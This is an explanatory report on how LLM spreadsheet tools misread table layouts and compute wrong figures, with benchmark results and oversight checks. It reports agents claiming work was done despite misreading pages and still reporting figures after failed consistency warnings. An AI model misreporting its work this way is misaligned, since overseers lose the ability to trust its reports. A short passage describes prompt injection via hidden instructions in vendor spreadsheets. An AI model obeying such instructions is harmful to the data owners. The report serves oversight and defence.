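# Human oversight of data analysis by large language models in business and government: how errors reach decisions and which checks catch them

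## How a language model analyses a spreadsheet, and where people can check it

Human oversight of AI data analysis means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system produces from their data. This report covers large language models (LLMs), which learned from enormous amounts of text to answer requests in words, computer code or spreadsheet formulas. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on them. A finance officer or a council official can open a workbook (a spreadsheet file, whose tabs are called sheets) and type a question in ordinary English. The model returns a figure with a paragraph explaining it, and somebody then acts on the figure.

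People can now use language models inside their spreadsheet programs. Microsoft sells Copilot inside Excel, and in November 2026 it also put Excel inside Copilot (Constantin, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, 2026). Google builds Gemini into Sheets. OpenAI and Anthropic offer add-ins that appear in a panel beside the cells.

An analyst who types a question instead of filtering the rows and writing the formula has to find out afterwards how the figure was calculated. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) describe a shift from writing analyses to evaluating them. They expect misunderstandings to persist whichever model is used, because ordinary language is imprecise.

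The hardest mistakes to evaluate are silent errors, which are wrong results that look normal and come with no crash, warning or sign of doubt. Excel flags some errors, such as division by zero, which fills the cell with #DIV/0!. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* lists six error messages specific to the COPILOT function, an experimental Excel formula that passed a request to an LLM. They covered problems such as a missing licence, a slow server and an overlong request, but none was for a wrong answer. When ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, asked the function for the states of Australia, the list included the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which are not states. People often make silent errors in spreadsheets too, but the person who built the sheet can at least explain what they meant to do.

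### The council's workbook

Take an invented case. A council pays two firms to clean four of its sites and will keep whichever costs less per hour. Its rules also send any spending above £500,000 to open competition. The figures sit on one sheet, shown here with Excel's row numbers and column letters:

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractor | Site | Cost | Work |
| 2 | | | £000 | Hours |
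| 3 | A | Site 1 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 4 | A | Site 2 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 5 | A | Subtotal | 210 | 9,000 |
| 6 | B | Site 3 | 200 | 8,000 |
| 7 | B | Site 4 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 8 | B | Subtotal | 240 | 10,000 |

Sheets like this are common in offices. The header takes up two rows, the costs are in thousands of pounds, and each contractor has a subtotal row that repeats the money and hours above it. A person sees this at a glance. These features are part of the table structure, which is everything about a table's layout that gives its cells meaning. It can also include merged cells, filters, colours and comments.

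Contractor A charged £210,000 for 9,000 hours, or £23.33 an hour. Contractor B charged £240,000 for 10,000 hours, or £24.00 an hour. A is 67 pence an hour cheaper, so the council should keep A. Total spending is £450,000, which is £50,000 under the limit, and no competition is necessary.

### Four ways to get an answer

An LLM asked which contractor is cheaper can reach an answer in four quite different ways, and the answer may look the same in each case.

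The simplest method is to read the cells as text and answer directly. Software copies the contents of the cells into the request, and the LLM writes its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. The COPILOT function worked this way. In Microsoft's example, a formula joined the word "Classify", a range of cells, a few more words and a second range. The model received one sentence, with the contents of the cells in place of the ranges.

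No step on this route is exact, because the LLM finds the right cells, interprets them and produces the digits of the result by the same process that produces its prose. It will probably get £23.33 right, since the sum is small, but it does not use a calculator, and £23.73 would look just as plausible. Microsoft also warned in an earlier edition of its instructions that the same formula might return a different result on recalculation. That is awkward in a workbook, where people expect a cell to change only when its inputs do.

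On the next route, the LLM writes a short program, runs it and reports the result. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does this for some analyses, using Python, a common programming language. An LLM that works in steps and uses tools in this way (opening the file, running code, reading the result, trying again) is called an agent. The computer does the arithmetic exactly as the code instructs, so running the same code on the same file again should produce the same figure.

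To write the code, the LLM has to decide which row holds the headers, which rows to keep, what unit the costs are in and what the question means. Gu and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a hypothetical analyst who wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned, but asks how many "items" from that month were returned. The AI writes code, runs it and answers 5. The analyst reads the AI's explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, but two colleagues doing the analysis by hand get 2. The arithmetic in the code is correct, but it adds up the units returned, while the analyst wanted the number of different products. The word "items" could mean either.

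Models can still make mistakes when they have the data and can run code on it. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested several models at the research organisation Mathematica on 35 statistical tasks with data from a large American household survey. Models that could open the data and run code did far better than models that could do neither. This is limited evidence that running code is better than reading cells directly, because the models without code had no data to read and could only recall or guess. Even with data and code, accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% depending on the model. Survey data with statistical weights is harder to analyse than a cleaning contract, and newer models may well score higher.

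In a third route, the LLM writes formulas into the workbook. Copilot does this in its editing mode, using Excel's ordinary features so that the content stays editable, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. For contractor A, the LLM might write =C5\*1000/D5 in an empty cell. Excel calculates the result exactly and updates it whenever the cost or the hours change. The LLM has to interpret the spreadsheet to choose the cells and the factor of 1,000, which is right only because the costs are in thousands.

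Formulas make oversight easier because they keep the method in the file. A colleague who doesn't know Python can click on the cell and see that it uses C5 and D5. But these tools can also type plain values into cells, and a typed 23.33 looks the same as a calculated one until somebody clicks on it. The user also doesn't always choose whether the tool uses formulas or code. 9to5Google reported that Gemini in Google Sheets turns complex requests into Python and handles simpler ones with formulas.

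In the last route, the LLM makes a new table. It goes through documents or rows one at a time, extracting a fact or attaching a label, and ordinary software then counts or adds up the results. Google's AI function for Sheets can mark each customer message as a compliment, an exchange request or a return request. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* suggests similar jobs, such as sorting transactions into expense types or copying the line items of a PDF invoice into a template. Suppose the council's 6,000 hours at site 1 came from invoices in this way. The software would add up the hours exactly, but the total would depend on the LLM's single reading of each invoice and its judgement of whether the work was routine cleaning or a one-off job.

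The new table looks like data because nothing marks its labels as interpretations. In Google Sheets, when a user inserts the AI function's output, the version history records the edit under the user's name, according to Google. The labels can also go out of date, because Sheets does not prompt for a refresh when cells referenced in the wording of the request change.

### From file to decision

Whatever the route, the analysis follows the same steps. The LLM reads a file and forms an interpretation of what the table contains. A calculation follows, which may or may not be exact. The LLM then turns the result into a written conclusion, such as "Contractor A is cheaper and the council should keep it", and a person or a committee decides. Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. The people deciding may see only this conclusion, which doesn't show whether the LLM misread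 a header.

People can step in before the analysis, during it or after it.

Checking is easiest before the analysis begins, starting with the file. OpenAI asks for descriptive column names in the first row and one record per row, and advises against blank rows or several unrelated tables on a sheet. The council's sheet fails the first two points because its units are in the second row and some of its rows are subtotals, not records. An official could fix that in two minutes, or could at least tell the model that costs are in thousands and ask it to ignore the subtotal rows and divide total cost by total hours for each contractor. Several products will also draw up a plan for approval. Copilot has a mode for this, and Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* tells users to review Gemini's plan. A plan that included "sum column C" would show the council's problem before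 the model calculated any figures.

The source of a file also matters, because a spreadsheet from outside the organisation can contain hidden instructions to the LLM, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic lists vendor files among the risks and reports that its testing found cases where such instructions could make Claude for Excel change critical data. A council should take this risk seriously if it gets its figures from the contractors it is comparing.

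During the analysis, the person can watch and interrupt. Copilot shows its reasoning in a side panel while it edits, with a Stop button. OpenAI says ChatGPT links its answers to the cells they refer to and asks permission before making changes. Asking permission is an example of what specialists call a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A request to write a formula into cell E5 lets an official protect what was already there, but it doesn't show whether the formula is correct. An official who has approved twenty harmless edits may also approve the next one without reading it.

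After the analysis, a person can inspect the record the LLM leaves. Claude highlights the cells it has changed, links its answers to the cells they rest on, and can log its actions on a separate sheet. Together these give a partial record of provenance, meaning the cells, filters and operations that produced a figure. The chat history is stored in the user's browser rather than in the workbook, and does not sync between devices. Anthropic's audit logs for large customers exclude the add-in's activity, but customers who have enabled a separate compliance service can retrieve the sessions there.

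OpenAI suggests verifying a couple of key numbers as a final check before sharing results or making a decision. This is worth doing, but its usefulness depends heavily on which numbers people choose. An official who confirms that site 1 cost £120,000 and site 2 cost £90,000 has checked two correct inputs but has not checked the cost per hour.

### What the makers say about high-stakes use

Microsoft warned users not to use Excel's COPILOT function for numerical calculations, for looking up data in their own workbook, or for "financial reporting, legal documents, or other high-stakes scenarios". It recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE for anything that needed accuracy or reproducibility. The function never got past testing, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*, and Microsoft withdrew it on 14 September 2026. In its notice,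 *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), Microsoft referred to streamlining the product, did not mention accuracy, and directed users to the Copilot side panel.

Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* gives a separate warning for the side panel. It advises against using Copilot "for decisions in sensitive areas", such as finance, law and medicine. It adds that Copilot's explanations of its work may be inaccurate even though they are fluent and grammatical, and that users should verify anything it creates before relying on it. This is good advice, but it seems inconsistent with Microsoft's introduction to the same product, which opens with updating budgets and creating financial models, since budgets are presumably used to make financial decisions.

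The other three makers also leave the checking to the customer, but their warnings differ slightly. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini features as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* states that ChatGPT is not a financial, legal or tax adviser and that its output may be incomplete or incorrect, though the add-in includes ready-made skills for financial modelling. Anthropic also promotes Claude for financial models, but does not recommend it for final client work without human review, for audit-critical calculations without verification, or as a replacement for the user's own financial judgement. Anthropic's wording is the most useful of these to an organisation writing its own rules, because it permits the work on condition that the output is reviewed or verified.

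Google and Microsoft have given some indication of how much checking is needed. Google announced that Gemini in Sheets had succeeded on 70.48% of SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of real-world spreadsheet-editing tasks with known correct answers. Google said this was close to the level of human experts, but Gemini still failed roughly three tasks in ten. Businesses have paid for Microsoft's Copilot licence since November 2023, but *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that chief executive Satya Nadella has conceded that the models had not been good enough for Copilot to do truly complex work in Excel.

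## How the model misreads the layout of a table

Besides the numbers on the screen, an Excel file holds formulas, pasted pictures, other sheets and the table structure that gives the cells their meaning. An LLM works from a copy of part of the file, which software makes either as plain text or as a data frame, a grid of values that a program can filter and add up. If the copy leaves something out, the LLM can only find it by going back to the file, and nothing in the copy shows that anything is missing.

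### Turning the workbook into text

Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, describe one conversion in enough detail to follow it cell by cell. A script reads each sheet from left to right and top to bottom and writes out the values with commas between the columns. Where a cell contains a formula, the script writes the last saved result and drops the formula. All the sheets go into one document, each under a line with its name. The council's sheet would come out like this:

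```
=== Sheet: Cleaning ===
Contractor,Site,Cost,Work
,,£000,Hours
A,Site 1,120,6000
A,Site 2,90,3000
A,Subtotal,210,9000
B,Site 3,200,8000
B,Site 4,40,2000
B,Subtotal,240,10000
```

The text keeps all the values, but it marks each column only by its position between commas and has no row numbers or column letters. To work out that the 40 beside site 4 means £40,000, the LLM has to match the third item on that line with the third item on each of the two header lines. A current LLM will probably do this correctly for four sites, but it is much harder with 150 companies and thirty columns.

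Merged cells lose more information, because Excel keeps the content of a merged block only in its top-left cell and the script writes the other cells as blanks. If the official had merged the three cells for contractor A and typed "A" once, the lines for site 2 and the subtotal would begin with a comma instead of the contractor's name.

Number formats disappear too, which sometimes helps. A cell that displays $1.2M comes out as 1200000.0, which is more exact. But some people put the unit into the format, so a cell containing 120 displays as £120k and comes out as just 120.

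The script also drops bold type, borders and colours. Ravnik and colleagues point out that bold usually marks a subtotal or a heading in financial workbooks. The council's official typed the word "Subtotal", but many people would have left column B empty and made the row bold. The line would then read "A,210,9000", which looks like an entry for a site whose name is missing.

### Loading it into a data frame

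When the LLM writes code, it often uses pandas, a Python library, to load the sheet into a data frame. By default, pandas takes the column names from the first row. For the council's sheet, these are Contractor, Site, Cost and Work. Pandas then reads the second header row, which contains "£000" and "Hours", as the first record.

Adding up the Cost column now fails because Python can't add text to a number. The error is useful because it shows that something is wrong with the header. The LLM usually gets past the error by telling pandas to convert the column to numbers and treat anything it can't convert as missing. The code then runs, but the unit is lost from the data.

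An LLM that printed the first few rows will have seen "£000" and may multiply by 1,000. If it doesn't, contractor A appears to cost 2.3 pence an hour, which nobody will believe. The same mistake is more dangerous in the test against the £500,000 limit. Code that compares a figure in thousands with 500,000 will find that no competition is needed, whether the council spent £450,000 or £4.5 million. An official who sees only "below the threshold" won't see any figure that looks wrong.

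Merged cells cause a silent error when code groups costs by contractor. Suppose "A" and "B" each appear once, in a cell merged across several rows. Only the first of those rows keeps the name when the table is loaded, and pandas by default leaves out rows with no contractor when it groups them. The totals of £120,000 for A and £200,000 for B therefore count only each contractor's first row. Copying each name down into the blanks below it fixes this, but doing the same in a column where a blank means there was no value fills it with false values.

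### How £450,000 becomes £900,000

Both conversions keep the council's subtotal rows, but those rows can still make the total wrong. Code that adds up the whole Cost column computes 120 + 90 + 210 + 200 + 40 + 240 = 900. This counts every pound twice, once in a site row and once in a subtotal, so the spending comes to £900,000 instead of £450,000. The wrong total is over the limit, so the council starts an open competition that its rules don't require.

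The arithmetic is exact and nothing crashes. The subtotals repeat the hours as well as the money, so contractor A now appears to have charged £420,000 for 18,000 hours, which is still £23.33 an hour. An official who recalculates the hourly cost by hand will find it correct and may trust the total as well.

The error also raises the average cost of a site from £112,500 to £150,000 and makes contractor B's subtotal appear to be the most expensive site. If the sheet had a grand total at the bottom, the sum would reach £1.35 million. A control total, which is a figure from an independent source such as the council's ledger, would expose these wrong sums.

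### Hidden rows, crossed-out rows and comments

A filter in Excel hides rows without deleting them. The script in FinSheet-Bench and pandas both copy hidden rows like any others. If an official has filtered out site 4, the screen shows contractor B charging £200,000 for 8,000 hours, or £25.00 an hour, while the LLM reports £24.00. The official may have hidden the row because it no longer counts, or to make the sheet easier to read. The LLM's input doesn't show the reason, and usually doesn't show that the row was hidden.

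Formatting can change the decision. Suppose a colleague crossed out site 1 because its figures were from the previous year. Contractor A then has £90,000 for 3,000 hours, or £30.00 an hour, and B is clearly cheaper. But the data frame still contains 120 and 6,000 without the strikethrough, so the LLM recommends A.

This kind of marking is common in the workbooks that Garre, Mehta and Chen collected to test LLMs (*GDP.xlsx*, 2026). The median workbook had four of the 13 features of structure and formatting they looked for. In some files, a fill colour or strikethrough marks records that need different treatment. In a rent workbook, comments record concessions and special cases. Loading a file into a data frame keeps the values but drops the formats, comments and drawings.

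### Old sheets and long files

A workbook often contains last year's sheet beside this year's. Pandas reads only the first sheet unless the code specifies another, so the LLM may answer from whichever comes first. If the workbook is instead converted to text, the LLM receives both years in one document and has to choose between them. Garre and colleagues found that in 24 of their 70 tasks, the answer depended on choosing the right source. One workbook had a tab labeled with the wrong year, and another had a summary total that left out a row.

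Some files are too long for an LLM to read whole, because it can take in only a limited number of tokens, the short pieces into which it divides text. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, had room for about 16,000 tokens and returned an error for six of the 24 files in FinSheet-Bench. Software that cuts off the end of a file to make it fit, however, may give no warning. For example, a government tool for reviewing contracts processed only the first 10,000 characters of each without warning.

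Newer models can take in far more text at once, but an agent working with code often doesn't read the whole file. It prints the first few rows, infers the table's layout from them and writes code for the rest. The first five records on the council's sheet happen to include a subtotal, so the agent may see it. If a sheet's first subtotal is in row 200, the printed rows will all look like ordinary records.

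### Reading fund reports as text

FinSheet-Bench tests how well models read spreadsheets that have been converted to text. Its files imitate the spreadsheets that private equity funds send investors to list the companies they own. Real reports are confidential, so Ravnik and colleagues kept the layouts of eight of them and replaced all the values. They then made two altered versions of each file, with about a third fewer rows and changes such as merged headers, blank columns or extra summary rows.

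Each model received the full text of a file and one question at a time, and had to answer without running code. There were ten model configurations and roughly 500 questions for each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% correctly, or about five in six. Results varied a great deal with the type of question:

| Type of question | Example | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
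| Simple lookup | How many funds are there? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Listing | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | Which funds have unsold investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Sums, averages and extremes | What is the average company value per fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many unsold investments per fund? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | List the companies by earnings | 37.5% | 79.2% |
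| Multi-step statistics | What is the median ratio of debt to earnings? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

Even the best three configurations got a third of the counting questions wrong, although counting looks like one of the easiest tasks in the table. Ravnik and colleagues think the difficulty is probably finding where one fund ends and the next begins, because a heading that stood out on the screen becomes just another line of text.

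The researchers attribute most of the other errors to weak calculation. The sorting results support this, because the models were much better at listing companies than at putting them in order. But the experiment doesn't distinguish between picking the wrong cells and adding up the right cells incorrectly. The researchers propose testing the two separately as part of future work.

In two versions of one file, rows naming each fund replaced the column that had named it. The average score was 55.2% on the first version and 86.2% on the second, the highest for any file. Both versions lacked the column, so its loss doesn't explain the gap, although Ravnik and colleagues suggest it made the first version harder. The second version also had a row of averages under each fund, which may have helped the models by showing where each fund ended or by giving them some of the answers. In most of the files,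 the models scored no worse on versions with summary rows than on the alternatives. This is only weak evidence that subtotals do no harm, because each version changed several things at once and the study doesn't report a separate error rate for subtotals.

Longer files also generally had lower scores, but they tended to have more funds and more complicated layouts. The largest file, with 152 companies in eight funds, had an average score of 48.6%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 55% on it even with extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%.

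The automatic marking accepted any number within 5% of the correct one, a margin wide enough to change a decision. The hourly rates of the council's two contractors differ by less than 3%, so £24.20 for contractor A would have been marked correct even though it would have made contractor B look cheaper.

The newest models in the study are from February 2026, and later ones would probably score higher. The study also tests LLMs only when they read the cells as text and calculate without tools. An agent that can run code should sort the values and compute the medians correctly if it loads the correct cells.

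### Workbooks with the tools switched on

GDP.xlsx gives agents those tools. Garre, Mehta and Chen of Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, asked professionals in 13 fields, from construction to healthcare, for requests they would make of a colleague. The test has 70 of these requests, each with a complete file. The files are 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files, with 2.18 million filled cells in all. The requests are short, and 58 of the 70 don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to find out where to look.

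Each agent could write Python, open the file with several spreadsheet tools and work for up to an hour. It then had to answer in writing. A second AI system, which could also open the file, marked the answer against yes-or-no criteria written by experts. There are 791 criteria, about 11 per task. In 39 tasks, the criteria require the agent to find every item in a set and include nothing else.

Garre and colleagues tested 20 model configurations from 12 developers, giving each five attempts at every task. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts on average, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. No other configuration exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%.

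The strict rule lowers these numbers considerably. If an agent met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 40% of its attempts. The rule still seems right for a list that somebody will act on, because a landlord whose list omits a third of the leases that are about to change has a serious problem, even if the rest of the list is accurate.

In one of the four failed attempts that Garre and colleagues analysed, Muse Spark 1.3 was asked for tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that the tenant could use to leave early. It correctly returned six of the nine that qualified. The three it missed qualified only through a break clause, which was recorded on a tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of the three. A reviewer who checked every line of the answer against the workbook would find no mistake, and could discover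 the error only by searching the workbook for tenancies that the answer left out.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with a dictionary of codes from a clinical study. Asked which codes identified patients who had not left home for more than four weeks, it listed only three of the eight, though again all the codes it listed were correct. The request also covered arthritis, but the answer didn't mention that the study's first form had no field for it.

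In the third case, an engineer wanted the location and number of a power cabinet in an equipment register with about 16,000 filled cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a cabinet that a list in the workbook linked to auxiliary power. The correct cabinet was labelled only in a diagram pasted onto another sheet, so no search of the cells would have found it.

The fourth failure is the most worrying for anyone who approves decisions. A workbook tracked whether products had the certificates they needed for production. Two products looked equally ready on the main sheet, and GPT-6 Astra recommended both. A pending certificate was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it, and the model wrote that the workbook did not show who was. That information was on another tab, which showed that only one product was cleared. A manager would probably read the model's statement as a sign of careful work,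 although the model had stopped looking before it found the information.

The agents could have found all of this evidence. A few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded picture in a workbook, and a model with vision can open the pictures. In these cases the agents answered before they had looked everywhere.

The tasks behind the best model's 38.3% score are hard by design, because the professionals started from work on which AI models had already failed them. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the model gets everyday spreadsheet questions right. The same models do much better on easier work. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, although it could see them only as screenshots. The few points that models lost came mostly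 from misreading the page, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway. An office's own error rate probably lies between these extremes, depending on how untidy its files are.

The GDP.xlsx scores are also from 30 September 2026, and progress on this test has been fast. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in FinSheet-Bench, passed only about 10%. Models released since then may well do better.

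### Giving the layout back to the model

Developers can try to preserve the structure when they convert the file, most simply by including more information about each cell. Along with the value 210, the LLM would receive the address C5, a note that the cell is bold, and any formula, such as =SUM(C3:C4). The formula alone would show that row 5 is a subtotal. The added detail makes the text several times longer, so it usually has to be compressed, for example by describing a block of similar cells once. This brings back the risk of dropping the one cell that differs from its neighbours.

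Another option is to show the model a picture of the sheet, which preserves colours, borders and merged headings. But a picture doesn't show hidden rows, and dense tables of small digits are hard to read, as the misread values in the Artificial Analysis tests suggest. Giving the model a picture for the layout and the file for the numbers would be safer than giving it either alone.

Ravnik and colleagues propose dividing the work into stages. Models are very good at finding a single value, and four of the best five scored 100% when asked for one company's value at purchase. A program could therefore ask for every cell separately and do all the calculations itself, but for 100 companies and 15 columns that would take 1,500 requests, more than two hours and roughly $100. In their cheaper version, the LLM first identifies the headers and the boundaries between funds, then extracts one company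 at a time into a clean table, and ordinary software does the calculations. This helps oversight because a person can inspect the clean table before anyone uses it. But they have not tested the proposal, and it depends on the LLM getting the boundaries right at the start. Even the top models reached only 83% when asked how many funds there were.

The obvious improvement for agents is to search before they answer. Garre and colleagues suggest that agents list every tab and embedded object, compare the answer with each condition in the request, and scan for every entry that fits. These steps would address all four failures the researchers analysed. They also propose using their tasks to compare structure-aware encodings with loaders that keep only values, but they report no results, so it remains unclear how much such encodings would help on real workbooks.

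Even a perfect copy of the file would not answer every question about the data. People who use a workbook every day know which tab is out of date and which figure the finance team trusts, but they rarely write it down. An LLM can learn from the file that somebody crossed out site 1, but if that person never recorded the reason, the council will have to ask them.

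## How a calculation runs cleanly and gives the wrong figure

Suppose the LLM reads the council's sheet correctly, finding both header rows, converting the costs to pounds and leaving out the subtotals. An official asks which contractor has the lower average cost per hour, and the LLM writes code that runs at the first attempt. The result is £25.00 for contractor A and £22.50 for contractor B, so the council keeps B, even though B is the more expensive firm.

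The code worked out an hourly rate for each site and then averaged the rates:

| Contractor | Rate at each site | Average of the site rates | Total cost ÷ total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20.00 (6,000 hours) and £30.00 (3,000 hours) | £25.00 | £23.33 |
| B | £25.00 (8,000 hours) and £20.00 (2,000 hours) | £22.50 | £24.00 |

A plain average gives every site the same weight. B's small, cheap site counts as much as its large, expensive one, so B looks cheaper than it is, while A looks more expensive than it is. The council pays by the hour, so each site should count in proportion to its hours. Dividing total cost by total hours does this.

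In pandas, the choice is between `(cost / hours).mean()` and `cost.sum() / hours.sum()`. Both are valid code, and the official's word "average" fits either. The first would correctly answer a different question, such as what the council would pay per hour if it bought equal hours at every site. Python stops with an error when code names a column that doesn't exist, but it doesn't check whether a formula answers the question.

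### What a question leaves open

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine an analyst looking for the region with the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. A system's query could run without error and still return the wrong region. It might add up revenue instead of averaging it, include the trial accounts, group customers by sales office, use the calendar quarter when the company means its financial quarter, or match customers to payments by name when two customers share one.

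They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write database queries for 100 questions, showing it only the question and the layout of the database. When it wrote the query directly, 84% of its queries ran but only 20% returned the correct result, and some of those correct results came from wrong computations. A larger model that could look at the data would do better, but the fact that a query ran would still be weak evidence that its answer was correct.

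A model can choose the wrong source before it calculates anything. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on open data from government portals. Some datasets had a separate table for each year but gave the year only in the accompanying description, so a model that ignored the description could query the wrong table. *OGDA* (2026), a study of agents that search large collections of files, includes cases where the necessary file was missing and the agent used a substitute.

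Hasegawa and colleagues examined the wrong answers from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributed 32.4% of them to missing or incorrect filters. In a typical case, a population table had rows for men, women and the total, and the model added up all three. The council's subtotals led to the same kind of error, but this table had no bold type or merged cells that could explain it.

Another 23.2% of the wrong answers came from errors in preparing the data, such as misread dates. To a British council, 3/4/2026 is 3 April, but pandas reads it as 4 March by default. If the council's financial year starts on 1 April, an invoice with that date moves into the previous year's spending. Code can also extract the wrong text. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), code that searched book records for a year of publication picked up part of an ISBN instead.

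Many questions need a join, which combines two tables by matching a column they share. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes losing valid rows this way as a typical join error. Suppose the council joins its costs to a list of site addresses that has "Site 04" where the cost sheet has "Site 4". The join drops that row, and contractor B's rate rises from £24.00 to £25.00. If the address list contains site 1 twice, the join counts that site's cost and hours twice, and contractor A's rate falls from £23.33 to £22.00.

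Missing values are easy to mishandle because pandas skips them when it adds up a column. If the hours for site 4 haven't arrived, the code divides all of B's £240,000 by the 8,000 hours at site 3 and gets £30.00. Dropping site 4's row gives £25.00, which is at least the correct rate for site 3.

An invoice entered twice inflates a total, but removing repeated rows can delete real payments. If the £120,000 for site 1 consists of twelve monthly payments of £10,000 and the file has no date column, a routine command to remove duplicates will leave a single payment of £10,000.

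Ordinary language also often leaves the denominator unclear. A shop that took £100,000 from 400 of its 1,000 registered customers earned £250 per customer if it counts only those who bought something, or £100 if it counts everyone registered.

Hu, Tok and colleagues (2026), in *BI-Agent and BI-Bench*, tested how models handle these choices together. They took 100 questions from real projects in Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software, and used the figures behind the original charts as the correct answers. GPT-5.5 answered 46.7% correctly when it wrote SQL, the standard database language, and 59.5% when it wrote Python. The large models' most common error was leaving out required rows or values. Extra tools for finding, reshaping and joining tables raised accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in SQL and 11 in Python.

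Scores like these probably understate what the models can do. *ELT-Bench-Verified* found correct outputs that the benchmark had marked wrong because the task was ambiguous or the official answer contained errors. Some benchmark questions are ambiguous in the same way as an official's question to a chatbot.

### Survey data and the right method

Government surveys often recruit more people from some groups than from others, and they give each respondent a weight, roughly the number of people in the population whom that respondent represents. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from a large US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. The unweighted average age of the 6,064 adults is 53.9, but the weighted estimate for the population is 48.8. Ignoring the weights resembles the council's mistake, because a plain average counts all rows equally even though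 they represent different numbers of people.

Mathematica designed its 35 tasks on American household data around problems of this kind, and Nigenda and colleagues compared the models' answers with estimates they had already validated. Some tasks required weighted population figures, and others required causal inference, which means working out whether one thing, such as a policy, caused another. Without data or code, the models made errors that were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. With both, the models still differed in accuracy, more so on the causal tasks than on the descriptive ones.

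When it could run code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right, but not every population estimate. This is surprising because causal methods are usually harder. It may be because a causal task tends to specify its method, while a population estimate depends on using the survey's documentation to work out which people to include and which weight to apply.

Poorly labelled variables and ambiguous descriptions reduced accuracy across the models, and Nigenda and colleagues conclude that AI systems amplify weak data governance. Their results support the weaker claim that the models don't overcome it. To show that the models amplify it, the researchers would have to compare them with human analysts who had the same poor documentation.

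Good documentation can also be very long. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 505 questions from official reports on 17 US national surveys. An agent had to find the relevant variables, weights and population definitions in documents that averaged 263,000 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 words. GPT-5, the best model tested, came within 5% of the published figure on about 69% of the questions.

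### An audit of the runs that scored zero

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is wrong, but not whether the user would have noticed. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fail Loudly* by running DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and code, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. The tasks ranged from questions about archaeological and legal files to calculations with financial data.

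DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. These silent errors occurred on 38% of all tasks. DS-STAR delivered nothing on 84 tasks, so about 42% of the results it did deliver were silent errors.

The researchers gave each silent error one of five main causes:

- wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong file, year or group of records
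- wrong transformation, such as a bad join
- wrong calculation
- wrong output, when the agent returned something other than what the task required
- fabricated or unsupported data

In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the code paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second. This produced a tidy table of 25 rows, only five of which paired entries of the same rank. In another task, an inner join dropped a whole year from the analysis.

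### Checking each operation against the data

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such errors while the agent works. RADAR first explores the files and records the source of each piece of content and how much of each file it has inspected. The agent then submits each operation in a fixed form that names its input tables and settings. RADAR records each operation's results, including columns and row counts, and uses these records to check later operations.

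Suppose the agent filters for rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the filter and shows the agent the list. If the list covers only part of the column, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" may appear further down. RADAR treats the list as complete when it has as many distinct values as the column and that number is within a set limit.

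The 25-row table fails a different check. When a query combines two tables that each have several rows, RADAR requires either a rule for pairing the rows or an explicit statement that the agent wants every combination. After the rejection, the agent paired the rankings by position. RADAR also rejects references to columns that aren't in any of the inputs.

Some results are suspicious without being clearly wrong. If a filter returns no rows, there may be no matching data, so RADAR sends the agent information about the values and lets the agent decide. But agents often ignore warnings. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned that a result had failed a consistency check still reported the figure in 64.4% of runs. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning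 from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the effect varied widely between models.

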